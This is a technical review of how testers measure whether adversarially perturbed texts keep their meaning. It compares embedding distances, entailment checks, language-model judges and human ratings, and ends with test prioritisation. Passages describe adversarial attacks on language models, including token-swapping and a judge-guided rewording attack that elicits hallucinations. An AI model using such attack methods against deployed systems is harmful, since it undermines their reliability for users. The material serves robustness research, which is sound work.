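Zhang and colleagues illustrate BERTScore's advantage over surface scores with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first repeats more words from the reference. BERTScore can pair "foreign" with "imported".

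The matching is greedy, so each token pairs with the most similar token in the other text, even if other tokens have already paired with it. Suppose the original is "it is not long and it is good" and the altered text is "it is not long and it is not good". Both occurrences of "not" in the altered text can pair with the single "not" in the original. If each word had one fixed vector, every token in both texts would have a perfect match and the score would be exactly 1. BERT gives the two occurrences somewhat different vectors, so the actual score is lower, but the drop may be small. Word Mover's Distance would reflect the extra "not", if the tester keeps stop words, because it has to account for all the weight in both texts.

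An optional weighting can make this worse. It multiplies each token's contribution by −ln(s), where s is the share of reference sentences that contain the token. If "not" occurs in one sentence in ten and "cliché" in one in a thousand, "not" has a third of the weight of "cliché". Rare words tend to indicate more about a text's subject, but "not" is common and can reverse the text's meaning.

Raw BERTScores are also hard to interpret because they occupy only a small part of the possible range. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate the average score b of a million random sentence pairs and rescale each score to (score − b)/(1 − b), so that unrelated sentences score about 0 and identical ones 1. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so if a negation scores as closer to the original than a paraphrase does, it still will after rescaling.

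### Recent tests on opposites and negation

Newer models still have difficulty with opposites. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) compared the cosines of synonym and antonym pairs at different layers of language models. In the Pythia family, the input embeddings separated the two slightly, but the separation disappeared in later layers. The paper still detected both relations in specific internal activations, so the models encoded information that the cosine did not show.

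In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Tosun and Ezerceli (2026) grouped 15 million Turkish words and phrases by meaning. Requiring a higher similarity often failed to keep opposites out of the groups, so they trained a separate classifier to tell synonyms, antonyms and other related words apart. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90%. A tester could add such a classifier to a search that swaps words, though the classifier would need labelled pairs for each language. Tosun and Ezerceli generated many of their pairs with a language model and checked them against dictionaries.

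Negation causes similar errors in whole sentences. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that common encoders give "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" a high cosine similarity. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested CLAP and WAVE-7B, two models that embed descriptions of sounds alongside recordings. It compared each negated description with a paraphrase and with the same description without the negation. On a scale where 1 means as close as the paraphrase and higher means closer, the description without the negation scored 1.07 in CLAP and 1.05 in WAVE-7B. A cosine threshold that accepts the typical paraphrase would therefore also accept the typical description with its negation removed.

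Both models were better at capturing which sounds a description mentioned than which one it ruled out. In WAVE-7B, two descriptions that differed only in which sound was negated, such as "rain but no thunder" and "thunder but no rain", still had a similarity of 0.90. These models learn to match text with audio, so models trained only on text may do better.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) helps explain the failure using a model that matches text to images. Adding "not" to a phrase moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length. The direction was fairly consistent, with an average cosine of 0.62 between the shifts for different phrases. The embeddings therefore encode the negation. But if the two vectors are equally long, a 31% shift still leaves a cosine of about 0.95, so the negation is lost when the tester reduces the vectors to one similarity score.

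*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* fine-tunes encoders on sets of three sentences written by a language model, so that they place a negated or hedged sentence farther from the original. Such training covers only the kinds of reversal in its examples.

### Entailment in both directions

One sentence entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. Two texts mean the same thing if each entails the other. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) use this definition in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*. For an original question q and an altered one q′, they require

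Eq(q, q′) = Entail(q ⇒ q′) and Entail(q′ ⇒ q).

Checking entailment in only one direction would accept a change from "the film is superb" to "the film is good", which loses information. Contradictions such as "the film is good" and "the film is not good" fail in both directions. The entailment model usually takes both texts as input together, so it can compare them word by word instead of relying on one vector for each text.

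Requiring two-way entailment is too strict for some tasks. "I enjoyed watching it" does not entail "the film is good", since people can enjoy bad films, but a sentiment classifier should label both as positive. A tester who applies this criterion discards such pairs and tests fewer ways of expressing the same sentiment.

Sharma and colleagues found that the entailment check took too much computation to run on every candidate in token-swapping attacks, so they filtered candidates by the cosine between sentence embeddings during the search and applied the entailment check only to the results. In a trial of one attack on two small models, the entailment check rejected most of the apparent successes that had passed the cosine filter (60% to 100%, depending on the cosine threshold). These percentages are uncertain because the published rates imply only about 12 to 15 questions per setting.

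### Asking a language model

A tester can also ask a large language model to compare the texts. The model may return a number, such as a similarity from 0 to 5, or a verdict of "equivalent" or "not equivalent". Sharma and colleagues implemented their entailment check this way, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. The prompt contains both questions and tells the model to imagine that it is an expert in their field. For a verdict of "equivalent", the new question has to meet these conditions:

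- It entails the original, and the original entails it.
- It adds no irrelevant information and leaves out no key information.
- It keeps the original meaning and terminology of the field.
- It has the same correct answer.

The model returns true or false with a brief explanation. Sharma and colleagues set it to always choose its most probable next token, which makes its answers more repeatable.

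The condition about the correct answer ties the comparison to the task, which is an advantage over every vector distance. For a sentiment test, the tester could instead ask whether two reviews deserve the same label, and "I enjoyed watching it" would probably pass. The prompt is then part of the measure, so rewording it may change the verdicts.

One of their attacks also uses the judge's verdict to guide the search. A language model proposes rewordings, and each receives a reward of H − λ(1 − E). H measures how badly the tested model's answer departs from its source text, and E is 1 if the judge finds the original and reworded questions equivalent and 0 otherwise. λ is large enough that the penalty for changing the question outweighs any gain from causing an error.

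Some changes in meaning still get through. In one published example, an attack changed "the total number of shares of common stock" in a question to "the total number per share of common stock". A careful reader could take the result as a different, rather confused question, and the tested model replied that it could not answer.

### Which semantic measures are metrics?

None of these measures is a strict metric between whole texts, and most fail for more than one reason.

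| Measure | Triangle inequality | Can different texts be at distance 0? |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between word vectors | holds | only if two words share a vector |
| Cosine distance | can fail | yes |
| Angular distance | holds | yes, if their vectors have the same direction |
| Word Mover's Distance, Euclidean cost | holds | yes, if they differ only in word order or stop words |
| 1 − BERTScore F | can fail | in principle |
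| Two-way entailment (0 if equivalent, 1 if not) | holds if every verdict is correct | yes, by design |
| Language model's score | no guarantee | yes |

Cosine distance fails the triangle inequality even in two dimensions. For vectors at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance across each 45-degree step is 0.29, but the distance from the first vector to the last is 1, which is more than the two steps combined. BERTScore has the same defect, since 1 − F is the cosine distance when each text has only one token.

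Kusner and colleagues call Word Mover's Distance a metric because it is built on the Euclidean distance between word vectors, which is a metric. This is correct for weighted sets of words but not for texts, because different texts can produce the same set. *WMDecompose* (2021) replaces Euclidean distance with cosine distance on the grounds that it captures word similarity better, but the triangle inequality is then no longer guaranteed.

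If a judge correctly decides that text A means the same as B, and B the same as C, it should also decide that A means the same as C. A real judge may break this rule by accepting each of several slight changes but rejecting their combined effect. It may also give a different answer when the tester swaps the order of the texts.

### Separate checks for naturalness

An altered text can be semantically close to the original even if nobody would write it. In *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) measured similarity with sentence encoders on a scale from 0 to 1, where perpendicular vectors score 0.5. Replacing "press" with "hit" in "press the delete key" gave a score of 0.98, and replacing it with "newspaper" still gave 0.80. Testers therefore often add separate checks for fluency and grammar.

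The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which shows how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of n tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)),

where p is the probability the model gives to token wₜ after the tokens before it. The earlier figure of about 13 equally likely tokens for English stories was a perplexity of this kind. In Sharma and colleagues' tests with one small model and questions about financial documents, the token-swapping attack GCG produced questions with a perplexity of 1,714, compared with 204 for questions that a language model had reworded. Both attacks had to keep the meaning, so the difference shows how much the semantic checks leave open.

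Ivankay and colleagues use the relative rise in perplexity, (PPL(s′) − PPL(s)) / PPL(s), with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the original text s has a perplexity of 50 and the altered text s′ has a perplexity of 75, the distance is 0.5. Dividing by the original's perplexity adjusts for originals that are already unusual, such as those full of rare names. Ivankay and colleagues also count the additional grammatical errors that the program LanguageTool finds, because readers notice these easily.

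These checks cover only form, so they do not catch false alarms such as "the film is bad". They are also unsuitable for testing robustness to typing errors, because they would reject inputs the tester wants, such as "the film is goood".

### Judging one model's inputs with another model

Every semantic distance described here depends on a trained model or on vectors that one produced, and that model may share weaknesses with the model under test. Suppose both are insensitive to the word "not". The distance model rates "the film is not good" as equivalent to "the film is good", the tested model labels both as positive, and the test records a success despite the error. A better classifier that correctly labels the first sentence as negative would fail the test.

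Sharma and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both as the judge and as one of the ten models they tested. To check whether it favoured its own answers, they compared its verdicts with human verdicts on answers from Gemini and from another model. It agreed with people to a similar degree on both. But that comparison covered only whether answers were faithful to their source, not whether the altered questions kept their meaning. Using a judge from a different developer reduces the risk of favouritism, though models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes.

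A search also makes a judge's rare mistakes more common among the results. Suppose a search tries 1,000 altered texts that a judge has accepted, and the judge was wrong about 10 of them. The tested model correctly changes its answer on those 10 and makes real errors on 5 of the other 990. The search reports 15 failures, of which 10 are false alarms, even though the judge was right about 99% of the texts. The share of false alarms grows as the tested model improves, because real errors get rarer while the judge's mistakes do not. A tester can filter out many of the false alarms by having people read the reported failures, which are far fewer than the candidates.

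## Which distances agree with readers about whether meaning was kept?

No distance tested against human judgments agrees with readers closely enough to replace them. Among three common translation scores, chrF has agreed best with readers, and semantic distances agree better when they give extra weight to the words that changed. Researchers still use the cosine between Universal Sentence Encoder embeddings, although *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) found no strong correlation between it and human ratings of altered film reviews. *LBA* reports this cosine but also uses GPT-4o to classify the altered texts and check how many keep the correct label.

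### Human ratings of perturbed sentences

Michel and colleagues asked people to rate how similar two sentences were in meaning, from 0 to 5. A rating of 0 means the meanings are completely different or one sentence is meaningless. At 3, the key information is the same but the details differ. At 4, the meanings are essentially the same but some expressions are unnatural, and at 5 both sentences are also well formed. Two people rated each pair, and a third decided when they disagreed.

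The sentences came from attacks on a French-to-English translation model. The attacks replaced one, two or three words in each of 900 French sentences, under one of three rules. The first rule allowed any replacement word, the second allowed only the ten nearest neighbours in the model's embedding space, and the third allowed only misspellings, made mostly by swapping letters inside the word. Raters compared each altered sentence with its original. They also compared 1,200 English translations with human translations, and 900 of the 1,200 came from altered French.

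Michel and colleagues then calculated the Pearson correlation between the ratings and each automatic score. The correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if the two quantities have no linear relation.

| Sentence pairs | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| All French | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| French, one word replaced | 0.351 | 0.352 | 0.486 |
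| French, two words replaced | 0.403 | 0.424 | 0.588 |
| French, three words replaced | 0.334 | 0.393 | 0.560 |
| French, any word allowed | 0.274 | 0.572 | 0.599 |
| French, nearest neighbours | 0.534 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
| French, misspellings | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.383 |
| All English | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF had the highest correlation in every row and BLEU the lowest. The lead of chrF over METEOR was statistically significant for French as a whole and for each number of replaced words, but not for English, where METEOR can draw on a list of synonyms.

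Part of the overall correlation comes from the number of changes, since a sentence with three replaced words usually has a lower rating and a lower score than a sentence with one. The rows for a fixed number of replaced words remove this effect, and chrF still has a correlation of 0.486 for a single replacement. Some of the remaining correlation probably reflects the difference between misspellings and new words. A misspelled word keeps some of its character n-grams, and readers can usually still recognise it. Among misspellings alone, the correlation for chrF is only 0.383.

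Even 0.586 is a moderate correlation. Its square is 0.34, so a linear relation with chrF accounts for only about a third of the variation in ratings.

Michel and colleagues report that 90% of the French pairs with a rating of 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78 out of 100. A tester who used 78 as a threshold would reject few good pairs of this kind, but the figure does not show how many bad pairs would pass. A suitable threshold also depends on sentence length. Among the variants of "the film is good", only the typo scores above 78, while "the movie is good" scores 41. The study included no full paraphrases of the French sentences, and chrF is likely to do much worse on those.

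### How often perturbations change the correct answer

A tester also needs to know how many reported failures are false alarms. Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, measured this by having people do the same tasks as the models. They used four methods to alter texts from five datasets, with 400 texts for each combination of method and dataset, for 8,000 test cases in total. Two datasets contain reviews labelled positive or negative. Two contain pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The fifth contains pairs of Quora questions, labelled by whether they mean the same. Classifiers built on BERT gave an answer that differed from the original label in 3,262 cases.

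Huang and colleagues drew 100 of these reported errors from each dataset. Three native English speakers with university degrees labelled each case and rated, from 1 to 5, how natural it was and how well it kept the original meaning. In 44% of the 500 cases, the majority label differed from the original label, so the report was a false alarm. If the same share applies to all 3,262 reports, about 1,800 were genuine errors.

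Of the altered texts, 71% changed the meaning, 57% were unnatural, and 15% had neither fault. Only 44% changed the correct label, so at least 27% changed the meaning but not the label. A filter that required identical meaning would discard these usable cases.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested nine word-replacement attacks using more than 3,000 original and altered film and service reviews. Each of 378 participants first labelled five altered and five original reviews without seeing two versions of the same text. They gave the dataset's label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered reviews. The table also shows where each attack gets its replacement words in TextAttack, the library the study used.

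| Attack | Source of replacement words | Readers chose the original label |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | counter-fitted word vectors | 87.5% |
| Kuleshov | counter-fitted word vectors | 86.8% |
| TextFooler | counter-fitted word vectors | 85.9% |
| FGA | counter-fitted word vectors | 84.2% |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | language model | 71.1% |
| PSO | HowNet, a database of word meanings | 63.5% |
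| BAE | language model | 55.4% |
| CLARE | language model | 55.4% |

Only the first four attacks had no statistically significant effect on readers' accuracy, and all four use the vectors that Mrkšić and colleagues adjusted to keep opposites apart. The three attacks that use a language model choose words that fit the surrounding text, and a word's opposite often fits too. For BAE and CLARE, readers did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The attacks also differ in their search methods and limits, so the source of the replacement words may not explain the whole pattern. Still, the pattern suggests that testers can prevent many false alarms by choosing replacements carefully.

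The alterations probably changed the label of fewer than 28% of reviews, because readers also disagreed with the dataset on 11% of the originals. If readers misread both kinds of review equally often, the true share is about 22%. Huang and colleagues' raters did not label the unaltered texts, so some of their 44% may also come from ordinary disagreement. Their figure could also be higher than 28% because three of their five datasets require comparing two texts, where a changed name or place is more likely to change the answer.

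Results are even worse on tasks that depend on exact facts. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that human raters judged only 7% of its altered texts to have kept the original meaning, 63% to have changed it, and 30% to be nonsense. The automatic evaluation had been much more favourable. The rated texts came from a fact-checking dataset, and nearly all targeted a classifier trained to resist attacks, which may have forced the search to make larger changes. The attack replaced words with a language model's suggestions and could also delete them, which probably explains much of the nonsense.

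In *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2022) altered translations to attack programs that score them. Annotators judged the altered translation as good as the original in only 9% of cases. A change can leave sentiment unaffected but make a translation wrong, as when "Bill is rich" becomes "Tom is rich".

Readers also disagree with one another, which limits how well any distance can match them. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When three of Leiter and colleagues' annotators sorted 40 altered translations into "same", "worse" and "much worse", kappa was between 0.30 and 0.37 for each pair. With coarser categories, it rose to 0.64. Huang and colleagues report a similar statistic, Fleiss' kappa, of 0.76 for their labelling tasks. Readers seem to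 agree more readily on the correct answer than on how much the meaning has changed, although the studies used different texts.

### Correlation, AUC and average precision

A distance can correlate strongly with readers' ratings and still be a poor filter. Suppose readers rate six altered texts 0, 0, 3, 3, 4 and 4 for similarity to their originals, and a measure scores them 0.10, 0.10, 0.92, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.90. The correlation is 0.97 because the measure separates the two unrelated texts from the rest. But if only the texts rated 4 have kept their meaning, every threshold that accepts them also accepts the texts rated 3. Search methods for adversarial examples mostly produce texts like those rated 3, which almost keep their meaning, so the tester needs a measure that separates them from texts that do keep it.

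Two other statistics measure how well a score separates two groups. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen text that kept its meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen one that did not. The curve plots the share of texts accepted from the first group against the share accepted from the second, at every threshold. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the example, the texts rated 4 score higher than those rated 0 but lower than those rated 3, so the AUC is 0.5.

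Average precision measures how well a ranking places the texts being sought near the top. Suppose a tester ranks four texts from least to most similar to find the two that changed meaning, and those two come first and third. The share of correct finds is 1/1 at first place and 2/3 at third, and the mean of these gives an average precision of 0.83. Unlike AUC, average precision depends on how common the sought texts are. A random ranking scores about 0.7 if 70% of the texts have changed meaning and about 0.1 if 10% have. So average precision is useful for comparing distances on one dataset but misleading across datasets.

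Huang and colleagues found that a measure can correlate highly with readers' ratings but filter poorly. On short film reviews, the sentence encoder InferSent had a correlation of 0.96, higher than the 0.93 of their own method, but its AUC was 0.68 against 0.82. On the harder of the two sentence-pair datasets, InferSent had a correlation of 0.93 and an AUC of only 0.61. They don't say whether they calculated correlations over single cases or group averages. Averaging cancels out errors on individual cases, so it could explain much of the gap between correlation and AUC. AUC is the better guide here because a tester decides about individual texts.

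### Comparing the words around each change

Huang and colleagues designed their method, also called AEON, for texts that are mostly identical to the original. In such texts, the many unchanged words can hide the effect of the changed one. The method has four steps:

1. Split both texts into tokens and use Levenshtein distance to find the positions where they differ.
2. Run a language model such as BERT on each text to get an embedding for every token in its context.
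3. Around each change, take a window that extends two tokens to either side, and calculate the cosine between the two versions of the window.
4. Calculate the cosine between the two whole texts and combine the results.

The final score is

similarity = 0.1 × (lowest window cosine) + 0.2 × (average window cosine) + 0.7 × (whole-text cosine).

Suppose changing one word in a long review gives a whole-text cosine of 0.99 and a window cosine of 0.60. The score is 0.06 + 0.12 + 0.693 ≈ 0.87, much lower than the whole-text comparison alone would give. The lowest window has its own term so that several harmless changes cannot mask one damaging change.

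The windows also supply the context that determines a word's sense. One attack replaced "charged" with "indicted" in "leave an iPhone plugged into the charger after 100% charged". The two words are synonyms only when "charged" has its legal sense, and the neighbouring words help BERT's embeddings reflect which sense is meant.

The next table gives the AUC for separating texts that kept their meaning from those that did not, according to readers.

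| Measure | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews | Sentence pairs, simple | Sentence pairs, varied | Question pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| METEOR | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| BERTScore | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Neuron coverage (top-k) | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SimCSE | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
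| AEON | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

BLEU was barely better than guessing, and on the simple sentence pairs its correlation with the ratings was −0.36. Nearly all the words in each altered text match the original, so BLEU mostly reflects where the change is and how long the text is. BERTScore did little better, partly because it matches tokens greedily and partly because its embeddings place some opposites close together. Huang and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.846 between BERT's embeddings of "reject" and "accept", and 0.978 between those of "Tom" and "Jack".

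AEON had the highest AUC on average and on every dataset except question pairs. SimCSE, whose training pushes contradictory sentences apart, came second on average but did poorly on question pairs. Average precision showed the same pattern for AEON, with a mean of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for both SimCSE and top-k neuron coverage.

Neuron coverage comes from software testing and measures which parts of a neural network an input activates. The version in the table counts the neurons among the most active quarter of their layer for the altered text but not for the original. On question pairs, its AUC was 0.76 against 0.63 for AEON, and its average precision was 0.67 against 0.56. Huang and colleagues do not explain this exception. The classifier for this dataset was trained to decide whether two questions mean the same, so its neurons may be especially sensitive to changes in meaning. However,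 a distance based on the tested model's own neurons can miss any change that the model does not respond to.

AEON also gives each text a naturalness score. It hides one token at a time, uses BERT to estimate the probability of the hidden token from the rest, and combines the lowest and the average probability. Like perplexity, this score can miss a change of meaning. One attack changed "powerful" to "terrible" in a film review, and the result scored 0.22 for naturalness, just above the minimum of 0.21. AEON still rejected it because its meaning score was 0.58, well below the threshold of 0.87 for reviews.

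When Huang and colleagues kept only the cases that passed both thresholds, the share of false alarms fell from 44% to 26%, and the average rating for keeping the meaning rose from 2.6 to 3.4 out of 5. They do not report how many genuine errors the filter discarded. They also tuned the weights and thresholds, apparently on the same rated cases, so the improvement could be smaller on new texts.

The AEON filter did help in a separate training experiment. Huang and colleagues added misclassified test cases to a classifier's training data, in amounts from 5% to 25%. Adding cases that AEON ranked highly produced more accurate and more robust classifiers than adding randomly chosen cases. With random cases, accuracy and robustness dropped quickly as the amount grew, which Huang and colleagues attribute to wrong labels and poor-quality text.

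### Checking language-model judges against people

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to select paraphrases for testing models that screen chatbot answers for harmful content. They prompted it to be strict, to watch for negations and to answer only "yes" or "no". To check whether its verdicts agreed with those of human raters, they ran it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated from 0 to 5 and counted a pair as equivalent if its average rating was at least 4.

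The judge accepted 301 pairs as equivalent, and 193 of them were, a precision of 64%. It found 193 of the 338 equivalent pairs, a recall of 57%. Its accuracy was 82%, but a judge that always answered "no" would have reached 75% because most of the pairs were not equivalent.

Only 8 of the 108 mistaken acceptances had a rating below 2.5, so the judge could recognise related sentences but often could not tell close similarity from equivalence. Distances with a high correlation fail as filters for the same reason.

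Pinneri and Louizos describe the judge as having over 90% precision on very similar pairs. It reached that level only when they required a "yes" to have a probability of at least 0.98, which raised precision to 92% but cut recall to 6.5%. Such a strict threshold can suit a tester who has plenty of candidates and wants few false alarms. But the pairs that pass may be unusually simple rewordings, so the test could miss failures on more varied ones.

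Qwen 1.5 4B is a small model from 2024, so larger current models may do much better. Even so, the result shows why a tester should check the exact judge, prompt and threshold in use. Near misses from the attack itself are preferable for this check, because the benchmark's rated pairs are ordinary sentences, while an attack selects texts for their unusual effect on a model.

### How judges score one altered sentence

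Newer models also respond to features that have little to do with how much the meaning changed. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) changed a single sentence in extracts from Wikipedia and asked seven models to score the similarity of each original and its altered version from 0 to 100. The models were GPT-4o, three versions of GPT 5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), Claude 5 Sonnet, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4. Each extract had zero to nine sentences before the altered sentence and zero to nine after it.

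The three types of change were adding "not", swapping "and" with "or", and replacing a name, place or date with another from the same article. All seven models gave the lowest average scores to negations and the highest to swaps of "and" and "or". This is encouraging, since sentence embeddings often treat a negation as a small change. However, Aksoy and colleagues point out that their negations always insert the word "not", so a model could lower its score just by detecting the added word, regardless of what the sentence means.

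How much a negation lowered the score varied by model. For a single sentence and its negation, the average score ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 for GPT 5.6 Sol. In longer extracts with the original context, GPT-4o scored negations 37 points lower than swaps of "and" and "or", while the GPT 5.6 models scored them only 5 or 6 points lower.

Scores also rose with the length of the extract. In extracts of 15 to 19 sentences with one negation, GPT 5.6 Sol gave 99% of the pairs a score of at least 90, while GPT-4o did so for 16%. A tester who set the threshold at 90 would therefore accept nearly all of these negations with GPT 5.6 Sol and reject most of them with GPT-4o. A high score is defensible as a measure of how much of the document changed, but it is wrong if the altered sentence determines the correct label.

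Some judges' scores depended on where the change was. When the altered sentence was in the first half of the extract rather than the second, GPT-4o scored the pair up to 5.3 points lower and Gemma 4 up to 6.0 points lower. Both of these differences were for negations. For the other five models, the difference was at most about one point. These figures are for extracts that kept their original context.

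Aksoy and colleagues also replaced the surrounding sentences with text from an unrelated article. The two extracts in each pair still differed only in the altered sentence, but scores rose in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and change, by up to 9.7 points. Their explanation is that the altered sentence can contradict related text but not unrelated text. For example, stating that O'Hare is not busier than Midway conflicts with a passage about O'Hare as a major airport but not with one about the film *Goodfellas*. The rise was usually largest for negations, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

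The instructions also affected the scores. The standard prompt described what each quarter of the scale meant. Without these descriptions, Gemma 4's average score for a negation rose from 81 to 91, and the effect of position fell from 6.0 points to 0.9. With a rubric adapted from a sentence-similarity benchmark, the average was 64, down from 81 with the standard prompt. Gemma 4 still ranked the three types of change in the same order with every prompt.

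A fourth prompt was meant to make the comparison more objective. Gemma 4 listed the facts in each extract as subject, relation and object, and a program calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two lists. Even identical extracts scored only 58 on average, because the model worded the same facts differently each time. With the other prompts, identical extracts scored 100 more than 99% of the time. Comparing each text with itself is an easy way to check any judge for this inconsistency.

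Aksoy and colleagues collected no human ratings, so their results show how consistent the scores are but not which judge is right. The results imply that a tester cannot reuse a threshold from one model or prompt with another. This is another reason to ask a judge whether the correct answer has changed instead of asking for a score.

### A model judge beside cosine and edit distance

*perturber*, IBM's catalogue of perturbations, compares a model judge with two distances. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, assessed 313 pairs of original and perturbed texts three times each. It always found the same meaning after changes to layout, added padding or equivalent forms such as curly quotation marks. It found the same meaning 74% of the time after word-level changes, which include typos and synonyms. This rate averaged 67% for perturbations meant to preserve meaning and 15% for those that deliberately changed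 the content.

The judge's same-meaning rate had a Spearman correlation (the Pearson correlation of the ranks) of 0.57 with embedding cosine and −0.37 with edit distance. *perturber* treats cosine as redundant with the judge and edit distance as "nearly orthogonal" to it, meaning almost unrelated. It therefore uses edit distance as an independent check that the judge is not just approving texts that have hardly changed.

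A correlation of −0.37 is too strong to call "nearly orthogonal", since the judge tended to reject texts with more edits. Based on the squared correlations, edit distance accounts for about 14% of the variation in the judge's ranking and cosine for about 32%. Edit distance is therefore the more independent of the two, but cosine is far from redundant. If the correlation covers 313 independent pairs, sampling error would put the true value between about −0.46 and −0.27. The pairs came from only six original texts, so the real uncertainty is greater.

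The correlation may be negative because larger edits actually change the meaning more often, or because the judge is reacting to how much the wording changed. Only human ratings could distinguish these explanations, and *perturber* has none. At least one verdict looks doubtful. The judge accepted a rewording of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which seems to ask for a reason instead of a name.

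The rewordings give better evidence that the judge does not just approve near-copies. The median edit distance for a language model's meaning-preserving rewrites was as high as 0.52 of the text's length, yet the judge often still found the same meaning. It also rejected most of the deliberate changes of content. Edit distance and the judge's verdicts could still be related despite these results.

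*perturber* also lists twelve cases in which an apparently harmless edit turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and the answer options stayed the same. The judge rated every altered question as equivalent to the original.

| Change to the question | Correct answer before | Wrong answer after |
|---|---|---|
| "What best describes skin?" → "Whaft best describeSS skin?" | flexible | brittle |
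| "Which is a renewable resource?" → "Which isss aaaa renewable resource?" | trees | aluminum |
| "Which of these objects is opaque?" with doubled spaces | a brick wall | stained glass windows |
| "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" with "off" for "of" | wind | snow |

These are real failures, since a reader can see that the correct answer is the same. They also show that the output can change even when the distance between the inputs is very small. The doubled spaces add nothing to a distance that counts words, and "off" is one character away from "of".

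These twelve cases are examples selected to illustrate the problem, so they do not show how common it is. Across all 1,172 questions, average accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points with realistic typos, 1.9 with repeated letters, 0.9 with confused words such as "off" for "of", and 0.3 with doubled spaces. Because a perturbation can also turn wrong answers into correct ones, the averages do not reflect all of the instability. Confused words changed around fifty answers on each model, although the net change in accuracy was close to zero.

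## Which distances find or predict model failures?

A distance that poorly matches readers' judgments of whether two texts mean the same can still be useful if it helps a tester find failures sooner or predicts which changes to a text will cause them. Checking this requires the model's outputs and usually the correct answers, but not readers' judgments. Ordering tests by compression distance has exposed failures somewhat sooner on average than random order, though not on every task. Measures fitted to one model's behaviour can predict how it will respond to changes better than general-purpose distances do, but building them requires running the model many times.

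### Adaptive random testing

Adaptive random testing spreads a limited number of tests widely over the possible inputs. It comes from research on ordinary software and works as follows:

1. Run one input chosen at random.
2. Draw several candidates at random.
3. For each candidate, measure the distance to every test already run and keep the smallest value.
4. Run the candidate for which this smallest value is largest.
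5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose a tester has run "the film is good" and the candidates for the next test are "the film is goood", "the film is bad" and "the movie is good". Their Levenshtein distances from the first test are 1, 3 and 5, so the tester runs the farthest candidate, "the movie is good". If the other two are still candidates in the following round, the tester runs "the film is bad", because it is 3 edits from its nearest completed test and "the film is goood" is only 1 edit from its nearest.

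The method assumes that failures cluster. If the inputs lay along a line and the model failed on one unbroken stretch covering 10% of it, ten evenly spaced tests would be certain to hit that stretch, while ten random tests would miss it with a probability of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. If the failing inputs were scattered at random along the line, even spacing would give no advantage. For image classifiers, *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) notes that failing inputs often lie close together and may share one defect. For text, whether failures cluster depends on the distance used, because it determines which inputs are neighbours.

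### A trial on 46 tasks

Yoon and colleagues tested the method on prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with blanks for the input. They took 46 templates from two public collections of language tasks, BIG-Bench Hard and P3, which supply inputs with known answers. They ran the 26 BIG-Bench Hard templates on GPT-4o-mini, with up to 100 inputs each, and the 20 P3 templates on GPT-4o, with up to 1,000 each. The candidates came from these existing inputs, so the distance affected only the order of the tests.

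They compared random order with three distances: compression distance, the cosine distance between vectors of 2-grams, and the cosine distance between Sentence-BERT embeddings. They also included test set diameter, which extends compression distance from two texts to a whole set S:

diameter(S) = (C(S) − min C(s)) / max C(S without s),

where C is the compressed size and s ranges over the texts in S. For two texts, this is the ordinary compression distance. To select tests, a program starts with every input and repeatedly removes the one whose loss reduces the diameter least.

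The score in the trial was the average percentage of failures detected, or APFD. If m of n inputs make the model fail, and these inputs run at positions p₁ to pₘ, the usual formula is

APFD = 100 × (1 − (p₁ + … + pₘ)/(n × m) + 1/(2n)).

With ten inputs and two failures, the score is 90 if the failures come first and second, 50 if they come fifth and sixth, and 10 if they come last. Random order scores 50 on average.

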